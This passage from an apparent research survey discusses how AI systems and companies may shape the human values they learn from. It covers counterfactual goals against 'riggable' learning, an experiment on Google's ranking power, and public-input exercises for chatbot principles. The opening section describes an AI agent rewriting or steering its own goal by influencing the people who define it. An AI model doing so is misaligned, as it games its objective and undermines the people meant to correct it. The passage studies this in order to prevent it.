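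The proposed solution is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written on paper in an envelope. If the instruction is to follow the goal someone put there an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the instruction is to follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. If the instruction is to follow the goal that *would have been* there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, which is the equivalent of an unpublished level, the agent gains nothing by writing its own.

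In the grid experiments, agents with a goal of this kind didn't ask pointless questions or avoid useful ones. But the researchers had to choose a default course of action to define what would have happened, and they chose going to the mother. This made her answer correct by definition, so an ordinary agent that asked the father because he was closer lost points whenever the parents disagreed. For a chatbot, someone would have to make a similar choice about whose answers count and under what conditions.

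The approach also requires developers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable, so a developer who wants to avoid rigging gives up much of her ability to correct mistakes later. The system needs an estimate of what people would have valued without it, which is hard to get once everyone has been exposed to it. Even with a perfect estimate, the system would serve the values people would have had instead of the ones they have, including when they have changed their minds for good reasons.

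### Testing a platform's power from outside

Most of these methods depend on the developer's cooperation, but for *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran a randomised experiment on Google without Google's help. They built a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it in their ordinary browsing and made about 57,000 clicks.

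Moving the first result down one place reduced the share of searches in which people clicked it from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google normally showed advertisements or a shopping box, those features and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

The experiment estimates what the researchers call *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause with a given set of actions. Testing one of those actions gives a lower bound on this power, because another action might have a larger effect. To extend the result to a whole market, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner multiply it by the company's reach. If 80% of a site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two places, and the site would lose about 53% of that group if it lost its place,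 Google controls about 30% of the site's search traffic.

In every arrangement, the result that the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore have taken them as confirmation of whichever ranking it had used. Relevance also mattered, since the volunteers clicked Google's own first choice more often than the other results when each was at the top. Only the random swaps made it possible to tell how much of the clicking was due to relevance.

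Someone could use a similar extension to study chatbots, for example by hiding a recommendation or reordering the options in an answer. But it would measure immediate choices better than values. The method assumes that changing one search doesn't affect behavior in the next, so the researchers kept their changes too small to notice. A gradual change in someone's habits or beliefs would violate that assumption. The researchers also knew the 85 volunteers or had contacted them personally, although the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain.

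Competition might reduce a company's power to steer its users. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two companies with interchangeable products have no performative power, because users can leave whichever one tries to steer them. Personalised predictions increase a company's power. Competition may be less of a safeguard for values than the model suggests. If several companies train their chatbots in similar ways, each may have little power alone while all of them push users in the same direction.

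### What participants see before they answer

The organisers of a public-input exercise decide what participants see first. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults helped write principles for a chatbot made by Anthropic. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers started with 21 statements of their own to show what a useful one looked like, and seven of these came directly from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could write one.

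This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant almost everyone who wrote a statement had just read many others. About half the ideas in the final public principles overlapped with Anthropic's existing ones. The public may simply have agreed with the company, or the examples may have shaped what people wrote. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, because the final pool contained 275 statements. That is plausible but untested, and early statements can influence later ones. Running several separate panels with different opening statements, like the worlds in Music Lab, would have tested this.

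The organisers also excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after having problems with the data in a pilot without this filter. The filter made the answers more useful, but it removed the people AI was least likely to have influenced.

They scored each statement by multiplying its estimated levels of agreement in the two opinion groups they found. The lowest score selected was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% agreement in both groups, or 95% in one and 76% in the other. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it can't correct for an influence that both groups share.

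OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a narrower form of participation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four chatbot responses to difficult requests. A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback and that larger changes to the rules would need more deliberation. AI models also wrote all the responses, so participants could not choose an answer that no model had produced. The 80% agreement could mean that the rules are good or that people have learned from chatbots what a good answer looks like. Comparing heavy and light chatbot users would give some evidence about which explanation is right, though the two groups would differ in other ways.

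A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used criteria from the same exercise. Participants had ranked the responses before seeing six possible criteria for a good answer, which they rated and could add to. They couldn't see or copy the criteria that others wrote, but the six they were given may have influenced what they added. The researchers later asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank new responses. Both groups preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria slightly more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the criteria captured more than the effect of having taken part, but the new participants may also have used chatbots.

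Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could represent people in discussions they have no time to join. The 746 participants divided a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after each of three procedures. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy itself. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 respectively on a ten-point scale.

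Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of this change would have happened anyway, because random changes in either direction increase the average. The experiment had no group that simply answered twice, so we can't tell how much. The 1.5-point difference between the procedures is more informative, because participants went through them in random order. It suggests that taking part in person changed people's budgets slightly more than sending an agent did.

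### Whether deliberation distorts or improves

Whether those changes are a problem depends partly on what the organisers wanted to measure. In *deliberative polling*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, such changes are the purpose. A representative sample answers questions, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers again. The second set of answers is supposed to show what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn about the issue and discuss it.

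Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make the case for this approach in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. An ordinary poll collects quick answers to questions that somebody else has chosen. Like Kanwal and Tran, they doubt that there are neutral preferences to find, so they see no reason to treat the answers people give before a discussion as more authentic than those they give afterward. On this view, if someone hears a good argument and changes her mind, her later answer is a better guide to her values.

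The opposing case is that people who have deliberated no longer represent the public, most of whom have not. The organisers choose the briefing materials, the experts and the questions, and each choice can bias the result in ways participants don't notice. Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never met. A developer who trained a chatbot on the result would give millions of users the conclusions of a discussion they took no part in.

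Revel and Pénigaud accept much of this. They would use the results to help people understand one another's views and reconsider their own, but would not have the results determine policy automatically. That limits the damage from a badly run discussion. But someone still has to choose a chatbot's principles, and a developer who treats public input only as advice keeps the final decision.

Experiments can address part of the disagreement. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents spoke for invented people, and randomised features unrelated to the quality of an argument. Agents influenced the final budget more if they spoke later, wrote longer messages or were less cooperative, and their influence also varied with which company's model they were built on. Neither side would say that the last speaker deserves extra weight, so this kind of influence is distortion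 on either view, and organisers can measure it by randomising the speaking order. A change that remains after every such test could still result from a one-sided briefing, and someone has to read the briefing to check for that.
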